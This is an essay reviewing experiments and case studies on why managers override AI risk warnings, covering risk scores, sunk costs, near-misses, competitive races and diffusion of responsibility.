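Neither of these explains the whole pattern. The averages, in the order Domin and Klawitter list the questions, were 2.89, 2.66, 3.45, 2.72 and 3.25. They would have kept falling if people had only become more cautious with each question. Participants evidently distinguished between concerns, and were much less worried about a system that is hard to explain than about one that may be unfair. To find out whether naming a concern lowers willingness at all, researchers would have to name it to one random group and not to another before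 either answered any questions.

People who saw no score for the first system saw one for the second, so comparing their two answers could show whether the same person becomes more cautious when the risk is given as a number instead of in words. Domin and Klawitter don't report this comparison.

### The reasons people chose

At the end, Domin and Klawitter asked participants to choose the main reason for their decision from six answers. They compared everyone else with the 137 people who had seen no score for the first system and no stated purpose for the second.

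| Main reason | The 137 | Everyone else (818) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was close enough to the company's limit | 46.7% | 25.3% |
| Deciding against deployment would need more context | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| The company had already invested time and money | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Deployment could bring significant benefits | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| The assessment might not be accurate | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| No personal accountability for deciding against deployment | 2.2% | 7.5% |

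"Close enough" was the most common answer among the 137 who weren't given a number, but only the second most common among those who were. Domin and Klawitter suggest that a number makes the risk less ambiguous. This is plausible, since a manager told only "too much" can imagine that the system is barely over the limit, while one who sees 25% against a limit of 20% knows how far over it is. But distrust of the assessment was almost three times as common among those given a number. A number may lead managers to dispute the measurement instead of arguing that the system is nearly acceptable.

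The comparison is too muddled to establish either effect. Many of the 818, like the 137, had seen no score for the first system, so these are not the two groups from the main result. Everyone had also read about a system that scored 25% before choosing a reason. The 137 still had to choose between answers about an assessment of "too much risk". According to the article's appendix, they had read that the second system had a score of 25% "as was the case in the first scenario", although the first scenario had given them no score. Either that sentence confused them or the appendix lists it under the wrong group.

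A bigger problem is that Domin and Klawitter put the question to everyone, whatever they had decided, but almost all the answers are reasons to approve the system. Nobody could choose "it breaks the company's rule" or "it might hurt people". Since the averages leaned towards refusal, many participants must have picked a reason that didn't fit their decision. "Close enough to the limit" was the only answer that mentioned the limit, so some people who refused because of the limit may have ticked it. The 46.7% therefore doesn't measure the share of managers who excuse an override by calling the risk close enough.

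The answer about accountability, "I would not be personally accountable for deciding against deployment", is particularly hard to interpret. Taken literally, it is a reason to refuse, because a manager who won't be held accountable for refusing can do so safely. But it appears among the reasons to approve, which suggests that Domin and Klawitter meant something else, perhaps that nobody would hold the manager responsible either way. The 61 people in the larger group who chose it may have read it in either sense, so the 7.5% is not evidence that managers approve risky systems because they expect to escape blame.

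The wish for more context is easier to believe, because the text gave participants so little information. A real manager could ask the technology team what 25% means. But participants who gave this answer wanted more information before deciding *against* deployment. Someone who thinks this way treats launch as the default even when the company's rules forbid it.

Few participants gave the money already spent as their main reason. People may not notice or admit that past spending affects them, so their answers are a poor measure of its influence. Studies of escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue with a failing or risky course because of what has already gone into it, can test for this influence by varying the amount spent, but here every participant read that the company had invested heavily.

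### What the two groups can't show

Everyone in the experiment received a warning, so the experiment can't show how well warnings work. If people who had read nothing about risk would have averaged 8, then the words "too much ethical risk" lowered their willingness by more than three points, and the score lowered it by less than one more. If they would have averaged 5, the words barely mattered and the score accounted for most of the drop. A company deciding whether to review its systems at all needs to know which is closer to the truth.

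The experiment also can't show which part of the numerical version made the difference. The company's rule differed between the two texts, although Domin and Klawitter describe the presence of a risk score as the only difference. One group read about a general ban on too much risk, and the other read about a fixed limit of 20%. The second group could also see that the margin was five percentage points.

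Managers may have reacted to the score, to having a precise limit or to the margin by which the system exceeded it. If the limit matters most, a company should write down a clear rule, such as "no launch while a serious test failure is unresolved", which doesn't require a score. If the margin matters most, a score might have little effect on whether managers launch a system at 21% but a large effect at 60%. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some people a score without a limit, telling others only that the system is over the limit, and varying the score for the rest.

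### The 145 people who dropped out of the results

Random assignment makes two groups alike except for chance differences. If researchers then remove people because of something they did after reading the text, the groups may no longer be alike. *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) explains that this can bias a result by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. The bias can occur even if the same share of each group fails the check, because different kinds of people may fail in each.

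The bias can make an effect look weaker. Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment with 2,733 people on American attitudes to using nuclear weapons, and found stronger results when they kept everyone in. The bias can also create an effect that probably isn't there, as Varaine (2023) found in *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*. His participants read an invented news story about either economic decline or prosperity, then said which it described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, so a researcher who removed those who answered wrongly would mix up the effect of the story with the effect of those beliefs.

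In Domin and Klawitter's experiment, the first check asked people whether they knew they had been given an AI risk score, and only the group with a score had to answer it. A careless reader in that group who missed the score and approved the system would probably have failed, while an equally careless reader in the other group faced no such check on the first system. Removing careless people from only one group would make the score look more effective than it is.

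The exclusions may have inflated the effect, but they probably didn't produce all of it. Based on the published figures, all 145 excluded participants would have had to come from the group with a score, and to have given an average answer above 7, to erase the whole gap of 0.78 points. This is unlikely, because both groups also had to pass a check on the purpose of the second system, and some of the 145 presumably failed it. Domin and Klawitter could have avoided this uncertainty by testing people's attention before showing them the scenario.

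### Numbers that don't fit together

The reported statistics also contain an error. The main test has 913 degrees of freedom, which for a comparison of two groups should be the number of people minus two, implying 915 people. But the table of results lists 954, of whom 360 saw no score and 594 saw one. Domin and Klawitter don't explain why the groups differ so much in size. Elsewhere, they report that the sample contains exactly 360 women and 594 men.

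The likeliest explanation is that somebody copied the numbers of women and men into the wrong table, and that the real groups were about equal. Two other figures point the same way:

- Of the 277 people who read no purpose for the second system, 137 had also seen no score for the first. That is 49%, close to what an even split would produce. If only 360 of the 954 had seen no score, it should have been about 38%.
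- The test statistic that Domin and Klawitter report is 20.44. Recalculated from the published averages and standard deviations, it comes to about 20.3 for equal groups and 19.2 for groups of 360 and 594. Rounding can explain the small difference from 20.3 but not the larger one from 19.2.

In that case 913 may be a misprint for 953, which would match the full sample of 955. A more worrying explanation, that somebody compared women with men by mistake, doesn't fit, because the group of 360 had the higher average and Domin and Klawitter report that men were more willing than women to approve the system. Finding out what happened would require the raw data, but the effect is about 0.29 standard deviations whichever group sizes are right.

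Younger people were also more willing than older people to approve the system, but the risk score was reported to be the best predictor of people's decisions, ahead of age and sex. That claim has a related problem. A simple comparison of men and women has one degree of freedom for the groups, but the tests reported for sex and age each have three. This suggests that each test measured the combined effect of the score and the personal characteristic. Tests of a combined effect can't show which of the two mattered more.

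### From an imaginary launch to a real one

The participants were making an imaginary choice, and even perfect statistics would not have changed that. In *When Do Factorial Survey Experiments Predict Real Behavior?*, Möller and Petzold review 16 studies that compared people's answers to scenarios with real behaviour, in areas including hiring and corporate compliance, and describe the results as highly varied. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives one reason, drawing on an established theory of how intentions lead to actions. According to this theory, intentions predict behaviour less well when people have little control over the situation or face a high personal risk. Many managers who approve AI systems are in that position.

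The averages of 4.65 and 3.87 are a poor basis for estimating how often companies override warnings, because participants faced no consequences for approving or refusing the imaginary system. Real managers may override more warnings than the answers suggest, since they might lose a bonus or an ally by refusing. But they might also be more careful than someone earning $2 for a questionnaire, since they could lose their job over a scandal.

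The gap between the averages may carry over better, since the choice was hypothetical for both groups. But a real manager who reads "25%" can ask for a second test, request an exception or persuade the team to calculate the score differently, which the participants could not do. Any of these could weaken the score's effect. The effect could also be stronger in a real company, where a score above a written limit leaves a record that a lawyer may read later. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both whether people see a score and whether their choice has real consequences, then comparing the score's effect with and without those consequences.

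### IBM's part in the study, and what has followed it

When the article appeared in June 2025, Domin worked at IBM and Klawitter worked at the University of Notre Dame. They acknowledge support from the Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab. In 2020, IBM committed $20 million over ten years to the lab, according to the lab's *About Us* page. Domin has served as associate director of the lab, according to XPRIZE's *Dr. Heather Domin*, and Klawitter held the same title in 2022, according to The Observer's *Notre Dame hosts Rome Call for AI Ethics summit*.

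IBM has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI governance software, and the documentation, *Governing assets with watsonx.governance*, describes a questionnaire that customers can use to assess an AI system and give it a risk score. Domin and Klawitter advise organisations to invest in tools that produce such scores. There is no sign that IBM influenced the findings, and Domin and Klawitter disclose both Domin's employer and the lab's support. They also publish the full scenarios and questions, which make it possible to see several of the weaknesses above. But an independent repeat would be especially valuable, because this evidence for risk-scoring tools comes from people connected to a company that sells one.

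Nobody appears to have published one, or any direct follow-up. Other recent experiments with managers address different questions. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom to find out whether middle managers hold back the adoption of AI. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a favorable result afterwards. *Do managers accept artificial intelligence?* (2025) reports four experiments, with 2,025 participants in total, on whether the risk managers see in AI and their willingness to invest in it depend on which part of the business would use it. Both papers are about whether managers want AI in their companies, but a manager can be enthusiastic about AI and still refuse to launch a system that has failed its tests.

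## How do targets, money already spent and rivals push people towards launch?

Everyone in Domin and Klawitter's experiment read that the company had invested heavily and that the client stood to gain, so the experiment can't show how much either fact raised participants' willingness to launch. Other experiments have varied such pressures one at a time, but most studied students or online volunteers, and many had nothing to do with AI.

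### Goals that make a delay feel like a failure

A manager can err by launching a harmful system or by holding back a sound one. Crowe and Higgins, in *Regulatory focus and strategic inclinations*, proposed that people guard against different errors depending on their frame of mind. People with a promotion focus think about growth and accomplishment and try not to miss an opportunity, while people with a prevention focus think about security and responsibility and try not to make a mistake. A target of doubling the number of clients by June should encourage a promotion focus in the manager of the hiring tool, while a target of keeping existing clients should encourage a prevention focus.

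*Preventing promotion-focused goals* (Kirshner and Lawson, 2025) applied this idea to AI in four experiments with just over 400 people in total. Participants read about trade-offs between an AI system's performance and its fairness or explainability. Some of the wording appears in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisational goals can undermine responsible AI implementation*, an article from the researchers' own business school. One version described a digital marketing and retail firm as "striving to be a leader and one of the largest firms", while the other described it as "maintaining its position as a well-regarded firm".

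People who read the growth version were more willing to compromise on ethics for the firm's benefit and thought it less important that the firm's AI system be inclusive and free of unfair discrimination. Kirshner and Lawson argue that the goal affects the decision by weakening such values. One of their experiments measured how much people valued fairness, and another measured how much they valued explainability. A third intervened on the suspected link instead of only measuring it, which is a stronger test.

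The size of the effect is harder to judge, because UNSW BusinessThink calls the differences "noticeable" but gives no figures. If the four experiments were about equal in size and each compared two groups, each group had just over 50 people. An experiment that small has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 0.56 standard deviations or larger, almost twice the effect of Domin and Klawitter's risk score. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to overestimate its size.

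Kirshner and Lawson also claim that one compromise makes the next one easier. In their fourth experiment, a decision to compromise could weaken the values of people in the growth condition. They infer a feedback loop by combining this result with their earlier experiments, in which weaker values had gone with more compromise. To show the loop directly, researchers would have to assign the first compromise at random, then follow the same people to a second launch and count how many compromised again. Without random assignment, the people who compromise may be those who cared less about fairness from the beginning, and they would go on caring less even if there were no loop.

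The experiments compared people who had read different sentences about an imaginary firm, but UNSW BusinessThink describes the results as if the experiments had compared companies. Some participants may have taken the growth sentence as a hint about what their boss wanted. That might happen in a real company too, but a real manager usually has a growth target and a duty to avoid scandals at the same time.

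A launch date is a more concrete target than market leadership. In *AI, Uncertainty and Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior (UPOB)*, McHugh, Duane and Aamodt gave 201 people three stories about AI products. In one, a start-up skips testing its hiring tool on diverse data to meet a deadline set by market competition. The tool turns out to favour applicants who resemble its developers, and a junior colleague warns about it. Participants said whether they agreed with meeting the deadline and whether they agreed with suppressing the evidence of bias.

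Across the three stories they backed the questionable decision only 11.9% of the time, although 35% of them backed at least one. This is well below the share of Domin and Klawitter's participants who probably leaned towards approval, possibly because the stories spell out who gets hurt and describe leaders who put profit or reputation first. Support was 18.2% higher in relative terms when the harm was uncertain, as it is when a company cuts testing short, than when it was certain. The published figures imply a gap of only two percentage points, with 78 of 603 decisions backed when the harm was uncertain and 66 of 603 when it was certain.

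McHugh and colleagues call their participants technology professionals, but their listed recruitment criteria required only that people had a job and used technology more than once a day. More importantly, nobody read a version without the deadline, so the survey can't show how many more people would approve of cutting tests with a deadline than without one. It does show that most people, when asked, disapprove of cutting tests to meet a deadline.

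### Money already spent

Suppose the software company has spent $9 million on the hiring tool and expects $3 million in sales. Then the reviewers find the bias, and fixing it would cost $4 million. The $9 million is gone whatever the manager decides, so economists call it a sunk cost and advise ignoring it. The fix would cost more than the tool is expected to earn, so the company should drop the tool. A manager who can't bear to write off $9 million may pay for the fix anyway, or launch the tool with the bias still in it.

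The idea of escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action, goes back to *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976). Staw asked 240 undergraduates to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, while others read that another financial officer had already chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division either recovered or got worse, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

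Students who had made the first choice themselves gave about 0.49 standard deviations more to the same division. Bad news also increased the amount, by about 0.55 standard deviations, and the combination of personal responsibility and bad news had a particularly strong effect. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people put in more money to avoid admitting that they were wrong.

The result has not replicated well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment online with 400 people and the same materials. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

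| Average amount, in $ million | Made the first choice | Inherited the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad news | 8.41 | 6.99 |

People gave a division less money after bad news. Even those who had made the first choice themselves put less than half of the new money into a failing division. But they gave it $1.42 million (about 0.29 standard deviations) more than people who had inherited the choice. If roughly equal numbers of people read each of the six versions of the text, that difference is borderline statistically significant.

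Dhanda and colleagues call this partial support for Staw, but people's existing preferences can explain the gap without self-justification. Someone who picks the consumer division presumably thinks it is the better one, while many of the people who inherit that choice would have picked the other. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that choosers should therefore give more to their division whether the news is good or bad. Choosers in the replication did so, and the gap was larger after good news, when they had nothing to justify.

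Other attempts gave the original finding less support. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, also found none, though they used the condition in which Staw's effect should be strongest. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, gave somewhat more support. They used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news if they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss.

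These studies are mostly about who made the first choice, since Staw did not vary how much money it had cost. Other experiments do vary the amount, and several concern software. Mark Keil has worked on such experiments since the early 1990s, including the international series described in *Understanding Runaway Information Technology Projects* (Keil, Mixon and colleagues). *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) combined 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large effect, which was stronger for information technology than for other projects. A "large" effect is about 0.8 standard deviations, by the same convention that classes the risk score's effect as small.

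So the better-supported claim is that people are reluctant to abandon something expensive, whether or not it was their idea. But a project that has used up 90% of its budget is usually close to finished, so people may continue because they want to finish it, not because of the money already spent. Conlon and Garland found in 1993 that information about how complete a research project was mattered more than the sunk cost. Keil, Truex and Mixon studied the same two factors in software projects in *The effects of sunk cost and project completion* (1995). The distinction matters because a nearly finished project can be worth continuing. If the hiring tool needed only another $1 million to earn its $3 million, a manager would be right to continue, however much the company had already spent.

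All this evidence is also hard to apply to AI launches. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that most escalation experiments use hypothetical scenarios, and almost none test personal responsibility with real consequences. The experiments also ask people whether to put more money into something that is losing money, whereas a tool that fails a bias test may be very profitable for the manager's company, with the harm falling on applicants. Money already spent might push the manager to override the test result, but it might equally push them to pay for the repair, which also saves the investment. Nobody seems to have tested which is more common. Roughly 12% of Domin and Klawitter's participants chose past investment as their main reason, but that figure doesn't answer the question.

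### Launches that went well by luck

A company that has ignored warnings before and got away with it has another reason to launch. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version, and people rated the lucky manager much like the successful one. In another experiment, participants decided whether to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms took the risk more often, though everyone had the same information about the odds.

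Near-miss bias is the tendency to treat a lucky escape as a sign of safety. A good outcome is some evidence of safety, but often very little. Suppose a manager thinks a hiring tool is equally likely to be safe, with a 1% chance of causing a scandal at each launch, or dangerous, with a 20% chance. One launch without a scandal should lower the probability that the tool is dangerous from 50% to 45%, and three should lower it to 35%.

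A narrow escape should make people more worried about a tool. Suppose a client happens to discover a tool's bias the day before switching it on. If that happens with 30% of dangerous tools and 3% of sound ones, the probability that this tool is dangerous should rise from 50% to 91%. A manager who remembers only that nothing went wrong will treat the escape as another success. Harm may also have gone unnoticed if the rejected applicants don't know about the tool.

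Near-miss bias affects one person's judgement, while normalisation of deviance, a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, affects an organisation's standards. Her 1996 study concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers found reasons to accept that amount of damage, and it became the standard for the next flight.

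In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch largely believed they were following the rules. This makes overrides harder to prevent with a risk limit. If a company allows 21% against a limit of 20% because last year's 21% caused no trouble, the real limit has become 21%, and the next manager who launches at that level won't think they are overriding anything.

There were also explicit warnings. The official inquiry established that engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching the night before, and that their managers then reversed the company's recommendation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a few engineers warned repeatedly about the cold, and that pressure at both NASA and the contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. McHugh and colleagues are wrong to write that the engineers involved did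 not argue against launching.

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies are repeating mistakes that led to the Challenger disaster and others. They think companies too often treat a good test result as proof that a system is safe, when accidents also depend on how people use it, who hears about problems and what the organisation rewards. Their warning signs for AI include rewards for releasing products, safety reviewers who cannot veto a launch, and release cycles so rapid that there is no time to fix problems caused by the previous release.

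The risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test showing that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. A company can similarly change the assumptions behind an AI risk score if the people who want to launch also control how their staff calculate it.

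Kroll and colleagues chose these cases because they ended in disaster. The sample is therefore as lopsided as the public record of overrides, and it can't show how much such conditions raise the risk. The cases are more useful for showing how a warning can lose its force without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### Why a rival can make a careful company launch

Competition can lead a company to launch even if its managers judge the risk accurately. Suppose the market for hiring tools is worth $16 million. Launching now carries a 5% chance of costing the company $80 million, for an expected cost of $4 million. Waiting three months to fix the bias costs $1 million. With no rival, the company would expect to make $15 million by waiting and $12 million by launching now, so it waits.

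The company may also have a rival whose tool has the same fault. If both companies launch at the same time, whether now or later, they share the market equally. If only one launches now, it gets $14 million of the sales and the other gets $2 million. The table shows the company's profit after subtracting the expected cost of harm or the cost of the fix.

| Profit, in $ million | Rival waits | Rival launches now |
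|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 7 | 1 |
| Company launches now | 10 | 4 |

Whatever the rival does, the company makes $3 million more by launching. The rival faces the same figures, so both launch and each make $4 million, although each would have made $7 million if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The company also accepts more risk when it has a rival. It launches if the chance of the $80 million loss is below 8.75%, compared with 1.25% without the rival. A warning that the chance is 5% would therefore stop it from launching if it had no rival, but not if it had one.

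The result depends heavily on how much a company gains by launching early. If an early launch brought in $9 million of sales instead of $14 million, waiting would be more profitable whatever the rival did. Managers may not know which situation they are in, and someone who wants to launch has an incentive to exaggerate the advantage of launching first.

### What happens when people play such a game

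Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Races lasted at least five rounds and averaged nine. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, or the players shared it if they tied.

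A player who won or tied could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. In the two riskier versions, both players would have earned much more if both had chosen Safe, but participants often chose Unsafe, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

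Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The findings about rivalry came from searching the data for other patterns afterwards, so they need confirmation in a new experiment.

The clearest pattern is that people copied each other. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either, that raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%. Both players were also reacting to everything earlier in the race, so this doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

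The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, participants who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

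Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much more carefully people would have played alone. It also differed from a real override in two important ways. Nobody warned the players about a particular fault, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If a setback could hurt strangers instead, people might be more careful to protect them, or less careful because they wouldn't suffer the harm themselves. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, but the paper's report of two failed predictions is a reason to trust its other results.

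The effect of rivals is even harder to isolate in evidence from real companies. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, examined public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight even where it still formally exists. This is plausible, but all four companies compete with each other, and there is no company outside that competition to compare them with.

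### What people at AI companies said in 2026

The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* summarises an Axios report from November 2026, based on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused managers of putting competition ahead of safety. Some experts thought people could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new models.

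Executives at both companies justified their investments by citing the benefits they expect, including medical breakthroughs and faster scientific progress. They also argued that if the United States held back, China could overtake it. President Trump made a similar argument when he called proposals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the country against China.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea that speed and safety must conflict. He said Anthropic would not speed up training and deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control, and promised not to give in to pressure from business or politicians. That promise will be hardest to keep in the situation the payoff table describes, where the company that waits loses most of its sales. Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down, and some other executives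 supported him. A company in such a race that would prefer to be careful should want this, because a slowdown that binds everyone raises each company's payoff from $4 million to $7 million.

None of these statements shows how a particular launch decision was made. The interviewees were anonymous, and employees who think their company is reckless may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Executives also have a reason to mention China, because citing rivals sounds better than citing revenue. The reply to the two OpenAI employees who complained about monitoring is more direct evidence of time pressure, since the executives wrote it at the time and cited the release schedule.

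### The case for launching anyway

Executives who refuse to wait may still be right. Delays also harm people, though they are harder to identify than those harmed by a faulty system. If an AI system would help doctors catch a disease earlier, some patients will be worse off for every month it stays in testing. A company with a strong prevention focus may hold back a system that would have done much more good than harm.

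A careful company may also reduce the total harm by competing. Suppose its tool has a 5% chance of causing $400 million in harm if it serves the whole market, while a careless rival's tool has a 10% chance. The expected harm is $20 million if everyone uses the careful company's tool, $40 million if everyone uses the rival's, and $30 million if the two share the market equally. If the careful company then withdraws, its customers move to the rival's tool and the expected harm rises to $40 million.

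This argument works only if the rival would launch anyway and the customers would switch, and either assumption could be wrong. Some of the supermarket chains might go back to reading applications themselves, in which case the careful company's withdrawal reduces the harm. The rival might also be launching early only because it expects competition. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, people chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, which suggests that a company that launches to keep up can push its rivals to launch too.

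This argument is also easy to abuse, because every company can believe that it is the careful one. A manager who uses it to override a warning should have evidence that the rival's system is worse, such as test results for both tools, because the failed test of the company's own tool doesn't show how the two compare.

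## Does sharing a decision make people more willing to accept the risk?

A company that launches because its rival would launch anyway reasons much like a manager who approves a risky system because a colleague would have done so, since both expect the harm to happen regardless. Sharing a decision can also make people feel less responsible or expect less blame. Few AI launches depend on one person. The hiring tool in the earlier example passes through engineers, reviewers, a manager and a client before it rejects any applicants. Researchers have studied these effects of sharing a decision for almost sixty years, but mostly with students.

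### The students who heard a seizure

The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research that followed the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the attack and none had called the police, though the newspaper has since acknowledged that this account was flawed. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) suggested that each witness may have held back because there were other witnesses, rather than because of the apathy and moral decay that commentators had blamed.

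They tested this on 72 students at New York University. Each student sat alone in a room and used an intercom to discuss college life with what seemed to be one, two or five other students. All the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. Later he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and went silent. The students couldn't talk to the other listeners or find out what they were doing. The table shows how many left the room to report the seizure before the recording ended, and how long students took on average.

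| Other listeners | Students | Reported in time | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

The effect was large, although the groups were small (the 31% is 4 of 13 students). Everyone who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with 62% of those who believed four others could hear it.

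The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Students who knew that others were listening said this had made no difference to them. A manager who sincerely denies that sharing a decision affected them may therefore be wrong, although some product managers describe the effect themselves.

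Having more listeners made little difference to the victim's chance of getting help, because only one of them had to report the seizure. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of reporting it in time, the chance that at least one does is 84%, almost the same as the 85% for a single listener. Help would come later, though. After 45 seconds, about half of lone listeners had reported the seizure, while none of the people with four other listeners had.

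A company gets the same protection from having several people decide only if one objection is enough to stop a launch. If three of five people had to object, and each had a 31% chance of objecting, the chance of stopping the launch would be 18%.

### How a launch differs from an emergency

A bystander lets harm happen by doing nothing, whereas a manager who approves a harmful system helps to cause it. The students had seconds to react to a stranger's seizure and could not consult anyone. Managers usually have days or weeks to decide and can consult colleagues they know. Nobody in the experiment gained from the seizure, but a manager may get a bonus for the launch.

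The experiment better matches the position of an engineer or reviewer who notices the hiring tool's 74% ratio and assumes somebody else has told the manager. If the tool will launch unless someone objects, staying silent is enough to let the harm happen. The manager's position is closer to that of players in laboratory games who can gain money at a stranger's expense.

### Getting somebody else to choose

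Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which one person repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels they are only carrying out orders. An agent who wants to be hired again also has a reason to please the person who hired them.

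People can delegate a decision and get an unfair result without anyone ordering it. For example, a director who wants the hiring tool released can give the decision to a product manager who always meets deadlines, without saying that the bias doesn't matter.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, studied whether delegation also protects people from punishment. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth 3 Swiss francs. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or choose an unfair split of 9 points each for the first and second players and 1 each for the two recipients. The first player could also let the second player choose between these splits. In some versions, one recipient could then give up a point to take up to 7 points away from the others.

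The table shows the average number of points recipients took away after an unfair split. The last row comes from a separate version in which the first player could delegate only to a computerised die.

| Who chose the unfair split | Taken from first player | Taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| Die, after delegation | 2.98 | 0.68 |

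Delegating to another person reduced the first player's punishment by more than two thirds, while delegating to a die reduced it by about a third. In the die version, first players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points. Punishment also depended on the outcome, as recipients took only 0.24 points from the first player when the second player chose the fair split after delegation.

The first players seem to have anticipated this. When recipients could punish, 56% of first players delegated, compared with only 17% when recipients couldn't. Delegating was also the most profitable choice when punishment was possible, and in a ten-round version, people delegated more often as they gained experience.

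But delegation did not make unfair splits more common. When recipients could punish, 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split if the first player could delegate, and 38% if not. Most second players who were given the decision chose the fair split. Unlike the people in Hamman and colleagues' experiments, the first players could not pick someone who would do what they wanted. An executive who leaves the decision about the hiring tool to a careful reviewer may avoid blame and still reduce the risk to applicants.

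Bartling and Fischbacher measured each player's responsibility by how much their choice had raised the probability of the unfair split. This measure predicted punishment better than the size of the inequality or the players' apparent intentions. In the main version, the probability was 39% before anyone had chosen and 40% once the first player had delegated, so by this measure the second player bore nearly all the responsibility. Recipients punished the first player a little more than this would predict, giving them about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment.

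An executive might delegate to a manager known to launch 95% of the systems that reviewers flag. If the chance of a launch was 50% beforehand, delegating raises it by 45 points and the manager's approval raises it by only 5 more. By the same measure, the executive has 90% of the responsibility. But outsiders will see this only if they know the manager's record, and they are more likely to know who signed the approval.

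Even a delegate with little power can attract blame. In an experiment by Oexl and Grossman (2013), some intermediaries could choose only between two unfair outcomes. People still punished them more than they punished intermediaries when the first player had chosen an unfair outcome directly. A safety reviewer who must sign a launch form but can't stop the launch is in a similar position, and the signature may protect the manager more than it protects applicants.

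### When one refusal changes nothing

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, asked people to choose between receiving money and saving the life of a mouse. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one person took the money. In a group, a person's choice was therefore pivotal, meaning that it changed the outcome, only if the other seven all refused the money. A larger share of people took the money in groups than alone.

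Falk and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment that did not involve mice, and the effect grew when participants repeated the experiment. They also asked participants how likely they thought their own choice was to matter, and concluded that these beliefs were a main cause of the results.

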